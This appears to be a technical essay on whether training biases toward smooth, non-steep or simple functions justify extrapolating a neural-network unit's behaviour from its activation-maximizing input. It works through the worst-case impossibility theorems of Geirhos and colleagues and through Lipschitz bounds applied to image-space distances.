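# Spectral, smoothness and simplicity biases as grounds for extrapolating from a unit's maximizing input

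## Units, maximizing inputs and the argument for extrapolating from them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by computing many intermediate numbers. Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers represent. One of its older methods is to search for the input that maximizes a chosen number and infer the number's role from that input. If the search produces a picture full of feathers, the researcher concludes that the number represents feathers. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because it extrapolates from one synthetic picture to millions of photographs. One defence of this step is that training favours functions that vary slowly, have limited steepness and are simple, and that one well-chosen point could reveal a good deal about the rest of such a function.

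### Units as functions of the input

A unit is one scalar-valued component of a network. CaffeNet, for example, sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and its last layer has one output per category. The "bell pepper" output is a unit. The network's input is a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 154,587 numbers in total. Each image gives the unit exactly one value, so we can ignore the layers in between and write f(x) for the unit's activation on image x.

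Units inside the network work the same way. A unit can be a neuron or a channel, which is one filter applied at every position of the image, with its responses summed over all positions. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses channels for most of its pictures of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the widest definition, in which a unit "can be any scalar function of network inputs". This includes weighted sums of neurons and the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations using a large set of components, only a few of which are active on any one input.

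The choice of f matters even for a single category. A classifier turns its raw outputs z₁, z₂, … (the logits) into probabilities by the softmax formula, exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that this probability can be high because the other logits are small. An image that maximizes the bell-pepper probability may therefore contain little evidence of bell peppers and even less of anything else. Zhu and Cangelosi maximize the logit instead.

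### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the search itself under the name activation maximization. They looked for

x* = arg max f(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ,

that is, for the maximizing input x* among images of a fixed overall magnitude ρ. (Without some such limit the activation could often grow for ever as the pixel values grew.) For units beyond the first layer there is in general no formula for x*, so the method climbs towards it.

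The climb starts from a random image; Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel value uniformly between 0 and 1. The network processes this image and yields f(x). Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes weight updates in training, then yields the gradient ∇f(x), which holds one number for each pixel value: the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose. The image moves a little way in that direction,

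x ← x + η∇f(x),

where η is a small step size that the researcher picks by trial. The weights stay frozen throughout, so this is training turned around, with the input changing in place of the network. After every step Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the images in their dataset, and they stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. Later work often just fixes the number of steps: Olah and colleagues took 2,560, Zhu and Cangelosi 1,000.

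On a modern classifier, the bare procedure gives disappointing pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, ran it on CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output and obtained an image that the network classifies as a bell pepper but in which a person sees only fine-grained noise. Researchers therefore usually add an image prior, which is a penalty, transformation or generator that keeps the search near natural-looking images. With a penalty, the search maximizes f(x) − R(x), where R(x) is large for unnatural-looking images. Using the resulting pictures to interpret the unit is called feature visualization.

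### What users want from the picture

Erhan and colleagues stated their hope modestly. The pattern that excites a unit most, they wrote, "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". For a unit in the first layer the hope is fully justified, and it is worth seeing why. Such a unit, before any nonlinearity, computes f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Among images of magnitude ρ, the sum is largest when x points in the same direction as the weights, so x* = ρw/‖w‖: the maximizing input is a picture of the weights. From x*, its activation and the constant b, the activation on any other image follows exactly:

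f(x) = b + (f(x*) − b)(x*·x)/ρ².

One picture and two numbers determine the unit's response to every possible input, but only because we knew beforehand that the unit was linear. Deeper units are nonlinear, and researchers don't start with a formula for them.

The claims became stronger as the pictures improved. In 2017 Olah and colleagues called optimization "a powerful way to understand what a model is really looking for". They reasoned that a search from scratch separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. If a unit is active on a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch caused the activation. They also wrote that feature visualization would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, and wanted other tools alongside it.

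In one of their own cases, the search for an input that maximizes unit 143 of mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit is active on the tops of dogs' heads. They ran the search again with a term that pushed several images to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so they revised the guess to fur texture. Photographs that activate the unit broadly supported the revision, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. At each stage the researchers used the pictures to predict activations on inputs they had not yet shown the unit, and their first prediction, from a single maximizing input, was wrong.

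*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) turned this use into a criterion. If a visualization helps someone understand f, that person should be able to make meaningful predictions of f(x) for new x. The paper calls any rule that turns the visualization into such predictions a decoder. A person with a hunch about fur is a decoder, and so is the formula for linear units above. The criterion seems fair, because a user who could predict nothing from the picture would have learned only what the maximizing input looks like.

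Activation maximization is still in use, including on newer kinds of unit. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a late layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and ran activation maximization on its latents. For a latent that is most active on golf balls, the image went from noise to round shapes to something with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik took this as part of the evidence that the latent represents golf balls, then edited the network's weights based on that interpretation. *ADAPT* (2026) applies feature visualization to sparse-autoencoder latents in language models by searching over prompts. Neuroscientists use the method too. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, built a network model of human visual cortex, searched for images that maximize its predicted response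 in a chosen brain region, and showed them to people in a scanner. In four of five regions, the images made for a region produced a stronger response there than images made for the others, though the difference was statistically significant in three regions for one participant and only one region for the other. This comparison tests whether the response is high at its predicted peak, but not how it falls off from that peak on ordinary pictures.

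### Implicit bias and the data manifold

A function's maximum places almost no constraint on its values elsewhere, and Geirhos and colleagues prove several versions of this claim. Extrapolating from a unit's maximizing input x* therefore requires some further fact about the unit's function f. The defence discussed here appeals to implicit bias for that fact.

A network with millions of weights can fit the same training images in many ways. Different settings of the weights can give the same outputs on every training image but different outputs elsewhere, and the training objective scores these settings equally because it only measures performance on the training images. The architecture, the initial weights and the small steps of gradient descent together make training much more likely to produce some functions than others. This tendency is called an implicit bias because nobody wrote it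 into the objective as a penalty.

If training favors functions whose maxima are informative, extrapolation could work in practice, though without a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues leave this possibility open. Their proofs concern the worst case, and they ask, "does SGD lead to benign f more often?", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. They note that their counterexamples are quite simple functions, so we can't assume that training would never produce them. In their view, determining how often it does runs into large unsolved problems in learning theory.

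The second background idea is that natural inputs, the kind the network was trained on or is used on, occupy a tiny part of the input space. If we filled in CaffeNet's 154,587 input numbers at random, we would get static, and we could repeat this for a lifetime without getting a photograph. Shifting the camera or dimming the light moves smoothly from one natural input to another, so researchers picture this part of the space as a curved surface and call it the data manifold. This idealization is useful because the training images all lie on or near the surface. Away from it, the network's behaviour depends on the implicit bias.

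### The argument

With these terms the defence becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training yields units that vary slowly, are not steep, or are simple.
2. The search has found the unit's true maximum, or an input close to it.
3. The natural inputs of interest are near the maximizing input, or the form of the function relates them to it.
4. Therefore the unit's activations on those natural inputs can be predicted from the maximizing input.

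Premise 1 contains three different claims that people often treat as one, "networks are smooth". The first is slow variation, which means that the activation does not oscillate rapidly as the input changes. It corresponds to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly oscillating functions first. The second is limited steepness, which means a small Lipschitz constant, where the constant is the largest change in activation per unit of distance in the input. The third is simplicity, which means that the function has a short description or few parts.

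Slow oscillation, limited steepness and simplicity are different properties, even for a function of one variable. The function 0.001·sin(1000x) oscillates fast, but its slope never exceeds 1. A unit that gives 1 when the average brightness of an image is above one half and 0 otherwise is simple to describe, but it is infinitely steep at the threshold. So evidence that networks learn slow oscillations first is not by itself evidence that their units have limited steepness, and neither finding establishes that the units are simple. Limited steepness helps predict the activation for inputs close to x*, where it can't have fallen far. Simplicity could help at any distance, as in the linear case, provided the user knows which simple form the unit has.

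Premise 1 has a further gap. The training objective scores the network's output, so it shapes a hidden unit only through how later layers use that unit's activation, and a smooth output can be a sum of jagged components whose jumps cancel. A bias found in a classifier's outputs carries over fairly directly to an output unit like "bell pepper", but applying it to a channel in the middle of the network requires separate evidence.

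Erhan and colleagues provided early support for Premise 2 by starting the search from nine random images per unit. In third-layer units, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, because such a function can have many separate peaks. Their inputs were small, though, either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or 12 × 12 patches of natural images. On 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer settled on a single optimum. Agreement between starts is also weak evidence, because starts made of similar noise may all lead to the same local maximum. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that different starts often converge to similar images, and in the same passage described a unit in CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces. The search also doesn't always reach the local maximum it is approaching. Olah and colleagues saw continued improvement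 as they increased the number of steps exponentially, and concluded that the process had slowed down without converging. When the search includes an image prior, it maximizes f minus a penalty instead of f itself.

How much this weakens the argument depends on the prediction. We need only the value at x* to argue that a nearby input has an activation close to f(x*), even if the unit responds more strongly to some other input. But the claim that nothing excites the unit more than feathers do requires the global maximum.

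Premise 3 lets the extrapolation rest either on x* being near real images or on the form of the function. The first option looked doubtful from the beginning. Erhan and colleagues did not require the pixel values of x* to stay in the range of real images, and when they tried to enforce that range on the digits, the results got worse. The inputs they found resembled parts of images more than whole examples. Zhu and Cangelosi write that for present-day classifiers, an unconstrained search tends to move in directions far outside the manifold of natural images. Image priors bring it partway back, and how far is an empirical question. If x* remains far from every photograph, the argument has to rely on the form of the function instead.

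The argument's conclusion can be stronger or weaker. Someone might hope to predict a unit's activation on a new photograph exactly, or within some margin of error. The weakest version that Geirhos and colleagues consider is predicting only whether the activation will be closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. A person who says "this unit detects feathers" must be claiming at least roughly this much.

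## What a maximum reveals when nothing is assumed about the function

If we know only a unit's maximizing input, even the weakest conclusion of the argument fails, because we can't reliably tell whether the activation on a new input will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues proved this in 2024, along with similar results for the stronger conclusions. Their theorems are the baseline for judging what spectral bias, limited steepness or simplicity adds.

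### The set-up

An input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. For an image, d is the number of pixel values. Activations also lie between 0 and 1, and any bounded unit can be rescaled to fit this range. For each unit f, the user receives the input x_min with the lowest activation, the maximizing input x*, and their activations f_min and f_max.

This is more than users of feature visualization normally get, since many pictures come without a matching minimum. Geirhos and colleagues also in effect grant Premise 2, so their results would hold even with a better search.

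Here a decoder takes the four items and returns a complete function, meaning a prediction for every possible input. It may use unlimited computing time, but it can't look at f anywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues ask for three grades of prediction:

- exact: the prediction equals f(x) at every x;
- approximate: the prediction is within some margin ε of f(x) at every x;
- coarse: the prediction is on the correct side of the midpoint (f_min + f_max)/2, so the user knows whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

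A decoder's error here is the largest difference between the unit f and the decoder's prediction g over all inputs, written ‖f − g‖∞, so one large miss on a single unusual input is enough for the decoder to fail.

By their Proposition 1, a decoder that always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max has an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2, whatever the function. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, this decoder always predicts 0.5 and is never off by more than 0.5. It uses the two activation values but ignores both pictures, so the pictures are useful only if they help a decoder do better than this.

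### Two units with the same maximizing input

Theorem 1 rules out any guarantee of doing better for five classes of function: all functions, neural networks, trained neural networks (in a sense discussed below), piecewise affine functions, which consist of straight pieces, and monotone functions, which never decrease or never increase. For every decoder D and every f in one of these classes, the same class contains a function f′ with the same four items as f and

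‖f′ − D(x_min, x*, f_min, f_max)‖∞ ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

The proof is short enough to do with numbers. Let the input be a single number x, with a minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and a maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. Here are two functions that fit:

| x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5, climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.8, and stays there. f₂ makes the same climb earlier, between 0.2 and 0.5. (The flat stretches mean that other inputs tie for the minimum and maximum. A very slight tilt would break the ties and hardly change the numbers.)

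The decoder receives the items 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 1 in both cases, so it must return the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5, the true value is 0 for f₁ and 1 for f₂. If the decoder predicts 0.7, it is off by 0.7 on f₁ and by 0.3 on f₂. Predicting 0.5 gives the smallest worst-case error, 0.5 on each function. The decoder that ignored the pictures had the same error. In general, if two functions share their four items, any decoder has an error of at least half the largest gap between them on one of the two.

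For images, x could be the average brightness of a photograph. The same light grey picture then maximizes both units, but an ordinary photograph with an average brightness of 0.5 puts the first unit at its minimum and the second at its maximum.

Theorem 2 extends the result to the coarse prediction, and one input is enough to prove it. At x = 0.5, f₁ is below the midpoint and f₂ is above it, so whichever side the decoder picks is wrong for one of them.

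For f₁ and f₂, the result depends partly on judging decoders by their single worst input. A decoder that draws a straight line from 0 at x = 0.2 to 1 at x = 0.8 has an error of only 0.15 for either function, averaged evenly over all inputs, and it gets the coarse question right on 85% of inputs. Other pairs are much worse. Suppose one function is 0 everywhere except for a narrow spike up to 1 at x = 0.8, and the other is 1 everywhere except for a narrow dip to 0 at x = 0.2. These functions also share their four items, but they disagree almost everywhere. For at least one of them, any decoder has an average error close to 0.5 and does little better than chance on the coarse question. The impossibility therefore still holds when errors are averaged, but it needs very steep functions to hold at full strength.

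Users don't care about an even average over all inputs, since nearly all of those inputs are static. *Don't trust your eyes* gives every input equal weight when judging a decoder, while *Hard to Explain* (2024), which studies how much computation it takes to explain a model's decisions, argues that a formal account of interpretability must include the distribution of inputs. But considering only natural inputs does not remove the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that one can build networks whose maximizing inputs are unrelated to their behaviour on natural images.

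### Which assumptions fail and which succeed

Knowing that f is a neural network doesn't rule out f₁ or f₂, because a large enough network can represent any piecewise affine function exactly. Knowing that f never decreases doesn't rule them out either, because neither function decreases.

Theorem 3 shows that even for convex functions, no decoder can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range. Convexity excludes many shapes, since a convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, but very different functions can still share the same minimum and maximum. For example, two convex functions can both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first is 0 up to 0.2 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second stays at 0 until 0.6 and then rises twice as steeply. At x = 0.6 their values are 0.5 and 0, so a decoder must be off by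 at least 0.25 on one of them. The coarse prediction fails as well, since at x = 0.75 the first function is at about 0.69 and the second at about 0.38.

A quarter is only a lower bound, so convexity is less useful than that figure suggests. If we move the bend in the second function from 0.6 to 0.96, the gap at the bend grows to 0.95, and the unavoidable error grows to 0.475. As the bend approaches 1, the error approaches the original one half, again because the function becomes steeper.

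Geirhos and colleagues found few assumptions that are sufficient. If f is constant, or affine (a straight line) in a single input variable, the four items determine it completely. For affine functions of two or more variables, the four items are not always enough. A known limit on steepness allows only the coarse prediction, and only if the limit is tight enough. They note that their list of classes is not exhaustive, so some other assumption may do better.

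Geirhos and colleagues expect their theorems to extend to collections of maximizing inputs and to the photographs that activate a unit most, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently close to those peaks.

The paper's table gives "No" for most classes. A "No" means that for every f in the class, apart from a few special cases such as constant functions, there is another f′ in the class that has the same four items and that the decoder gets wrong. It can't mean that users misjudge most units, because a decoder that always returns one fixed function is entirely right about that function. A "Yes" is much stronger, since it requires a decoder that correctly predicts every function in the class at every input.

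The theorems are compatible with a researcher having been right about every unit they have looked at, but they rule out a guarantee based on the picture and the function class alone. A researcher who sees feathers can't tell from them whether the unit is f or f′. In a one-page summary of the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them, which fits this reading.

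### Worst case and typical case

Extrapolation can still be defended. The existence of an f′ that would make a sensible decoder fail does little harm if training almost never produces such a function.

Theorem 1 does not block this reply, even though trained networks are among the classes that fail, because it defines that class very permissively. A network belongs to it if there is some data distribution, of any kind, on which no function has a lower expected loss. To show that f₁ belongs, Geirhos and colleagues spread the inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and give each input x the label 1 with probability f₁(x) and the label 0 otherwise. The best possible prediction is then f₁(x) itself. The same construction works for f₂. The definition does not involve initial weights or gradient descent, and the data need not resemble photographs, so the theorem does not take implicit bias into account.

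Learning theory has had a similar dispute. In 1996 Wolpert proved one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which is that every learning algorithm has the same 50% accuracy on unseen examples when averaged over all possible ways of sorting inputs into two classes. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that learning algorithms still work because almost all the labelings in Wolpert's average have no pattern, and real problems are rarely like that. They measure pattern by the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels. At most about two in a million strings of labels have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress far more than that, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased toward short descriptions.

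Geirhos and colleagues describe their result as no free lunch "in spirit", so the same reply can be made to it. But their counterexamples are simple and come in large families, which gives them an answer to that reply that Wolpert's theorem lacks. f₁ and f₂ each have three straight pieces and the same maximum slope, and f₂ is just f₁ shifted to the left, so a preference for slow variation, limited steepness or simplicity gives no reason to expect one over the other. Such a preference might favour the straight line from 0.2 to 0.8, which is half as steep as either, but a user who bets on that line is wrong by 0.5 at x = 0.5 if the unit is f₁ or f₂. A strong enough bias against steepness would, however, exclude the spike and the dip, and with them the cases where a decoder does no better than chance.

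This suggests that the biases could realistically remove the most damaging counterexamples but leave milder ones. How much remains depends on how strong the biases are, so it isn't enough to know that networks prefer simple functions.

The training data will often determine whether a unit computes f₁ or f₂. For example, if the network needs to separate photographs of medium brightness from dark ones, training might well produce f₂. But a user who has only the maximizing input still doesn't know which function the unit computes. An implicit bias would help because it is supposed to push every unit toward the same known kind of function, so a decoder could rely on it without examining the unit first.

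A theorem about the typical case would have to show roughly that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the randomness of training, the decoder's average error on natural inputs is at most ε, where ε is clearly smaller than the error of always guessing the midpoint. This would replace "for every f" with a probability, and the largest error with an average over natural inputs. Geirhos and colleagues think it very possible that their counterexamples are more or less likely depending on the training data. They posed incorporating the learning algorithm into their negative results as an open problem, and it appears to remain open as of October 2026.

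*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), the closest later theory, narrows the class of functions instead. It studies explanations of a model's output at one data point, such as the gradient there. It starts from the functions the user already considers possible and keeps only those with the observed output at that point. An explanation is informative if it shrinks this remaining class to one that is worse, on average, at matching random labels on random points.

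For linear functions, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the output and gradient at one input determine the whole function. But if we allow linear functions with added wiggles, however small, the gradient stops being informative, because it may reflect only a wiggle. It is also uninformative over the class of all differentiable functions. It becomes informative again if the user knows limits on both the size of the gradient and how quickly it changes. A limit on its size alone is not enough. This supports the general idea behind Premise 1, that smoothness can let us infer something about other inputs from a local fact, and shows that the exact kind of smoothness matters.

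Günther and colleagues give an example that bears on maximizing inputs unlike any photograph. The possible inputs fill a square, but the data lie only on its diagonal. SHAP scores how much each input variable contributed to an output, and the version they consider also depends on the function's values off the diagonal. Changing those values can produce any desired scores without changing a single prediction on the data, so in this example the scores are uninformative about the function's behaviour on the data. An off-manifold maximizing input has the same weakness when nothing links the function's values there to its values on natural inputs.

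However, Günther and colleagues take the function as given and leave out how it was learned. A user can build a learning algorithm's biases into the class of possible functions, but someone must first establish what those biases are.

Some theorems about small networks do include the training algorithm. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) studies a two-layer network that learns from a teacher network's outputs. Once training is close enough to a solution, gradient descent aligns the learner's hidden units with the directions of the teacher's units. If a hidden unit's activation increases with a weighted sum of the inputs, its maximizing input at fixed magnitude points in the unit's direction, so training here would produce units whose maximizing inputs are meaningful. But these are first-layer units, whose form we know in advance, and the theorem doesn't cover the harder case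 of a unit many layers deep.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concerns a different problem, getting an AI system to report what it knows, but its impossibility results refer to the training procedure in a way that is useful here. It calls a procedure indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, training may output either one. For example, a procedure that continues until the system reaches some level of capability is not indifferent between a system above that level and one below it. If we apply this definition to units, the worst-case argument still counts against extrapolation as long as training is indifferent between f and f′. To answer the argument, a defender of extrapolation has to show that training favours the units on which the decoder is right.

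## Lipschitz bounds: how far a limit on steepness carries the prediction

A limit on steepness is the easiest assumption about trained units to turn into a prediction. A line of algebra gives the most the activation can have fallen at a given distance from the peak. But photographs are very far apart, which makes this bound less useful for predicting how a unit responds to them.

### The guarantee

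A unit f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖.

Here ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between pixel values. The smallest L that satisfies the bound for all pairs of inputs is the global Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function, it equals the largest gradient length anywhere in the input space. A local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity for a smaller region.

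If one of the two inputs is the maximizing input x*, the definition gives a guarantee:

f(x) ≥ f(x*) − L‖x − x*‖.

A local Lipschitz constant is enough for this if it holds along the whole straight line from x* to x, because the total drop is the slope added up along that line. The minimum gives a matching upper bound, f(x) ≤ f_min + L‖x − x_min‖.

In the earlier one-variable example, the activation has a minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and a maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. If we know that L = 2, then f(0.5) is at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and at most 0.6, because 0.5 is 0.3 away from both points. At x = 0.6 the activation is at least 0.6. The table gives the possible activations for other values of L.

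| Known limit L | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | f(0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 3.33 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

A unit with these extremes must have an L of at least 1.67, since it has to climb from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.6. If L is exactly 1.67, the unit must climb in a straight line, which determines every value in between.

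By Theorem 4 of Geirhos and colleagues, a known L stops improving the worst-case error once

2|f_max − f_min| ≤ L|x_max − x_min|.

Past this threshold, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint. The proof reuses f₁ and f₂ from the previous section. Each rises by the full 1 over a distance of 0.3, half of what is available, so its slope is about 3.33. Once L reaches that value, the user can't exclude either function. Theorem 5 gives the same threshold for the coarse prediction.

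Both theorems are about the worst-case input, so the guarantee still holds close to x*. Even with L = 10, the activation at 0.75 can't be below 0.5.

A Lipschitz bound below the threshold does improve the prediction. In the example with L = 2, a decoder that predicts the middle of each permitted interval is never off by more than 0.2. The largest errors occur at x = 0 and x = 1, where the activation is constrained from one side only. Theorem 4 also gives a lower bound on the error, which is 0.4 in this example. That seems too large by a factor of two, because the proof constructs two functions that differ by 0.4, and a decoder that predicts the midpoint between them is off by only 0.2.

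Geirhos and colleagues list the coarse prediction as possible "only for small L", but even a small L can leave some inputs undecided. With L = 2, one permitted function has the value 0.4 at x = 0.5 and another has 0.6, so the user can't tell whether the unit's value is above or below the midpoint. This uncertainty affects all inputs between 0.45 and 0.55, while the prediction is certain for the other 90%. A decoder that is right at every input requires L to be at its minimum of 1.67, though most users would presumably be happy with 90%.

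### The distance between images

Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Let these numbers range from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and consider two unrelated images. The squared difference at one pixel value is then 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 on average. Over the whole image the squares add up to about 18,800, so the two images are about 137 apart. (Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, but this doesn't affect the average of the squares. It only makes the distance vary more from pair to pair.)

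Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and x* is about as far from a photograph as two unrelated images are from each other, a distance of about 137. The Lipschitz bound guarantees an activation above 0.5 on that photograph only if 137L < 0.5, so L must be below about 0.0036.

That number is tiny, but a worse problem is that the guarantee depends only on distance. If L is below 0.0036, every image within 137 of x* has an activation above the midpoint, whether it shows feathers, doughnuts or a car park. So a unit that is strongly active on feathers and weakly active on most other things can't satisfy the condition, however it was trained. Only units that respond strongly to nearly everything could satisfy it, and interpreting those units doesn't require a maximizing input.

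To avoid this, x* would have to be much closer to the photographs that excite the unit than to the rest. If feather photographs were 50 away from x* and all others were 137 away, an L between 0.0036 and 0.01 would separate them. Pixel distance makes this hard, because moving a feather a few centimetres to the left changes thousands of pixel values. One could instead measure distance between activations in a later layer and use the Lipschitz constant of only the layers above it. Two feather photographs may well be close together there, but the user would still have to check that x* is close to them too, which is an empirical question that has little to do with how steep the unit is.

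The guarantee is also very pessimistic about direction, since it allows for every step away from x* going straight downhill. If a linear unit has a gradient of length L in 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/388 of its length along that gradient. Moving 137 in a random direction therefore changes the unit's activation by about 0.35L, whereas the guarantee allows for 137L. So a unit can be steep in the Lipschitz sense and barely respond to random noise. The difference between x* and a photograph is not random noise, though. Training makes networks respond to the ways photographs differ, and the search for x* moves along the gradient by design.

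Geirhos and colleagues state Theorems 4 and 5 for a single input variable and suggest extending them to images by using a different distance, the largest difference in any one pixel value. Under this distance, no two images are more than 1 apart. If x* and x_min differ by the full range in at least one pixel value, the threshold for a unit that ranges from 0 to 1 is L = 2. This is much larger than 0.0036 but still strict, because the new distance allows all the pixels to change at once. A unit with L = 2 can change by at most 0.8% of its range when every pixel value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Adversarial examples make it unlikely that the outputs of ordinary classifiers are that stable.

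### When the peak is flat on top

The bound above treats the unit as if it could start falling at full speed right at x*. If f is differentiable and x* is not at the edge of the allowed inputs, the gradient at x* is zero, and the activation needs some distance to pick up speed. Suppose the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. At distance t from the peak the slope is then at most Mt. Adding up the slope from 0 to r gives a total drop of at most Mr²/2, so

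f(x) ≥ f(x*) − (M/2)‖x − x*‖².

Close to the peak, the quadratic bound is much better than the linear one. In the one-variable example, let L = 2 and M = 40. At x = 0.75, the quadratic bound guarantees a value of at least 0.95, while the linear bound guarantees only 0.9. Further out, the slope can reach L but not exceed it, so the combined bound falls linearly. It still stays above the linear bound because the slope starts at zero at the peak. At x = 0.5, using both limits and applying the same reasoning at the minimum narrows the range of possible values from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55.

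This fits the finding of Günther and colleagues that a limit on the gradient's size alone is not enough. For images, however, the quadratic bound has the same problem as before, since it also depends only on distance. Keeping the activation above the midpoint at a distance of 137 requires an M below about 0.00005, which would again put every image within that distance above the midpoint.

The quadratic bound also needs conditions that common networks don't meet. Image classifiers usually use the ReLU nonlinearity, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) describes how a ReLU network divides its input space into cells and computes a different linear function in each. The gradient can jump where two cells meet, and then no finite M exists. A linear function has no peak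 inside a cell, so unless the top is a flat plateau, the maximum is at a corner where cells meet or at the edge of the allowed range. For example, the function 1 − 2|x − 0.8| peaks at a corner at x = 0.8 and immediately falls with a slope of 2 on either side. Rounding the corner makes M finite, but slight rounding leaves M large.

Pixel values are also bounded, and the search often pushes some of them to the limit. The gradient there can still point outward, so moving back inward lowers the activation immediately. Similarly, when the input's overall magnitude is fixed, as Erhan and colleagues did, the gradient at the solution points along x* and is generally not zero. With an image prior, the search stops where the gradient of f balances the gradient of the penalty, so f still slopes there too. The flat-topped peak is therefore a special case, and feature visualization will often stop where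 f is still sloping.

### How steep trained networks are

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard and in practice takes far too long for all but small networks, so researchers bound it from below and above.

The lower number is the largest slope measured across many inputs. A network with many outputs has a table of slopes at each input, called the Jacobian, with one row per output. The norm of this table is the largest change in the list of outputs per unit of distance in the input.

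The upper number comes from a rule that *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) uses to bound a whole network. If one function has the constant k₁ and the next has k₂, the two in sequence have a constant of at most k₁k₂. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a bound that holds for every input but can be extremely loose. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) gives an example with two neurons, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of their constants is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant of the pair is 0.

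Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked both numbers during training. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, which has 4,000 training examples with 40 input values each. The lower bound grew 63-fold during training with 256 hidden neurons and 40-fold with 65,536. A freshly initialized network is nearly flat, and training makes it steeper until it fits the data. In networks with two to five hidden layers, the lower bound after training grew roughly with the square of the depth, although the deeper networks were flatter at initialization.

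For ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the lower and upper bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was already about 10²⁷ before training. The true constant could in principle lie anywhere between the bounds, but Khromov and Singh argue that on realistic inputs it is close to the lower one. They took the 1,000 ImageNet training images with the largest Jacobian norms in a smaller network, ResNet18, and averaged them in pairs to make new images where the network might be even steeper. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. In a toy problem with two input variables, they covered the whole input space with a million test points. The steepest slope they found was 144, compared with 136 at the training points and an upper bound of 389. The steepest places were near the boundaries between classes.

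Khromov and Singh's figures for ResNet18 allow a rough comparison with the limit of 0.0036. They imply that the largest Jacobian norm over all ImageNet training images is about 279, measured after dividing pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the norm is about 1,240. This norm is for all 1,000 logits together, so at least one of them has a slope of at least 1,240/√1000, or about 39. For the guarantee to keep that logit above its midpoint at a distance of 137, its activation would have to range over more than 10,000. Logits are normally in the tens. If this one ranged over 50, it would be too steep for the guarantee by a factor of at least 200.

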